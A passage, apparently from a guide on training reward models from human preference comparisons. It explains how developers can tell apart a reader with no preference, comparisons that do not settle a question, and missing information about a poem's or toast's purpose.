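| No fact | A reader has no preference between the elegy and the ballad | Showing her both and letting her choose |
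| Data don't settle it | A reader's choices never separate short endings from reticent ones | Comparisons that include long, reticent endings |
| Missing input | A toast could be for a wedding or a comic sketch | Asking the user what it is for |

These limits can be hard to tell apart from the labels alone. An even split between two toasts could mean that labelers have no preference, or that half of them imagined a wedding and half a comedy sketch. Developers can test for a missing input by telling every labeler what the toast is for. If the labelers then mostly agree, the reward model lacked information about the toast's purpose.

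Developers can find questions that the data don't settle by training several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If the models agree on the training pairs but disagree about long endings that leave much unsaid, the comparisons don't settle how to score those endings. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data settle a question, because all the models may have learned the same mistake.

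It is much harder to establish that a reader has no preference. A reader who knows the purpose of a poem and has read both versions carefully may still decline to choose, or may choose differently on different occasions. This is evidence that she has no preference, but she could also be responding to something that neither she nor the developers have noticed. Developers should therefore look for a missing input before they conclude that she has no preference.

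Each of these limits may apply to a new kind of story at a different time. Before anyone has read it, there may be no fact about whether readers prefer it to a conventional one. After they read it, they may have a clear preference that the old comparisons don't reveal. Developers can then collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but the model may still need information about whether a particular reader has read this kind of story before.
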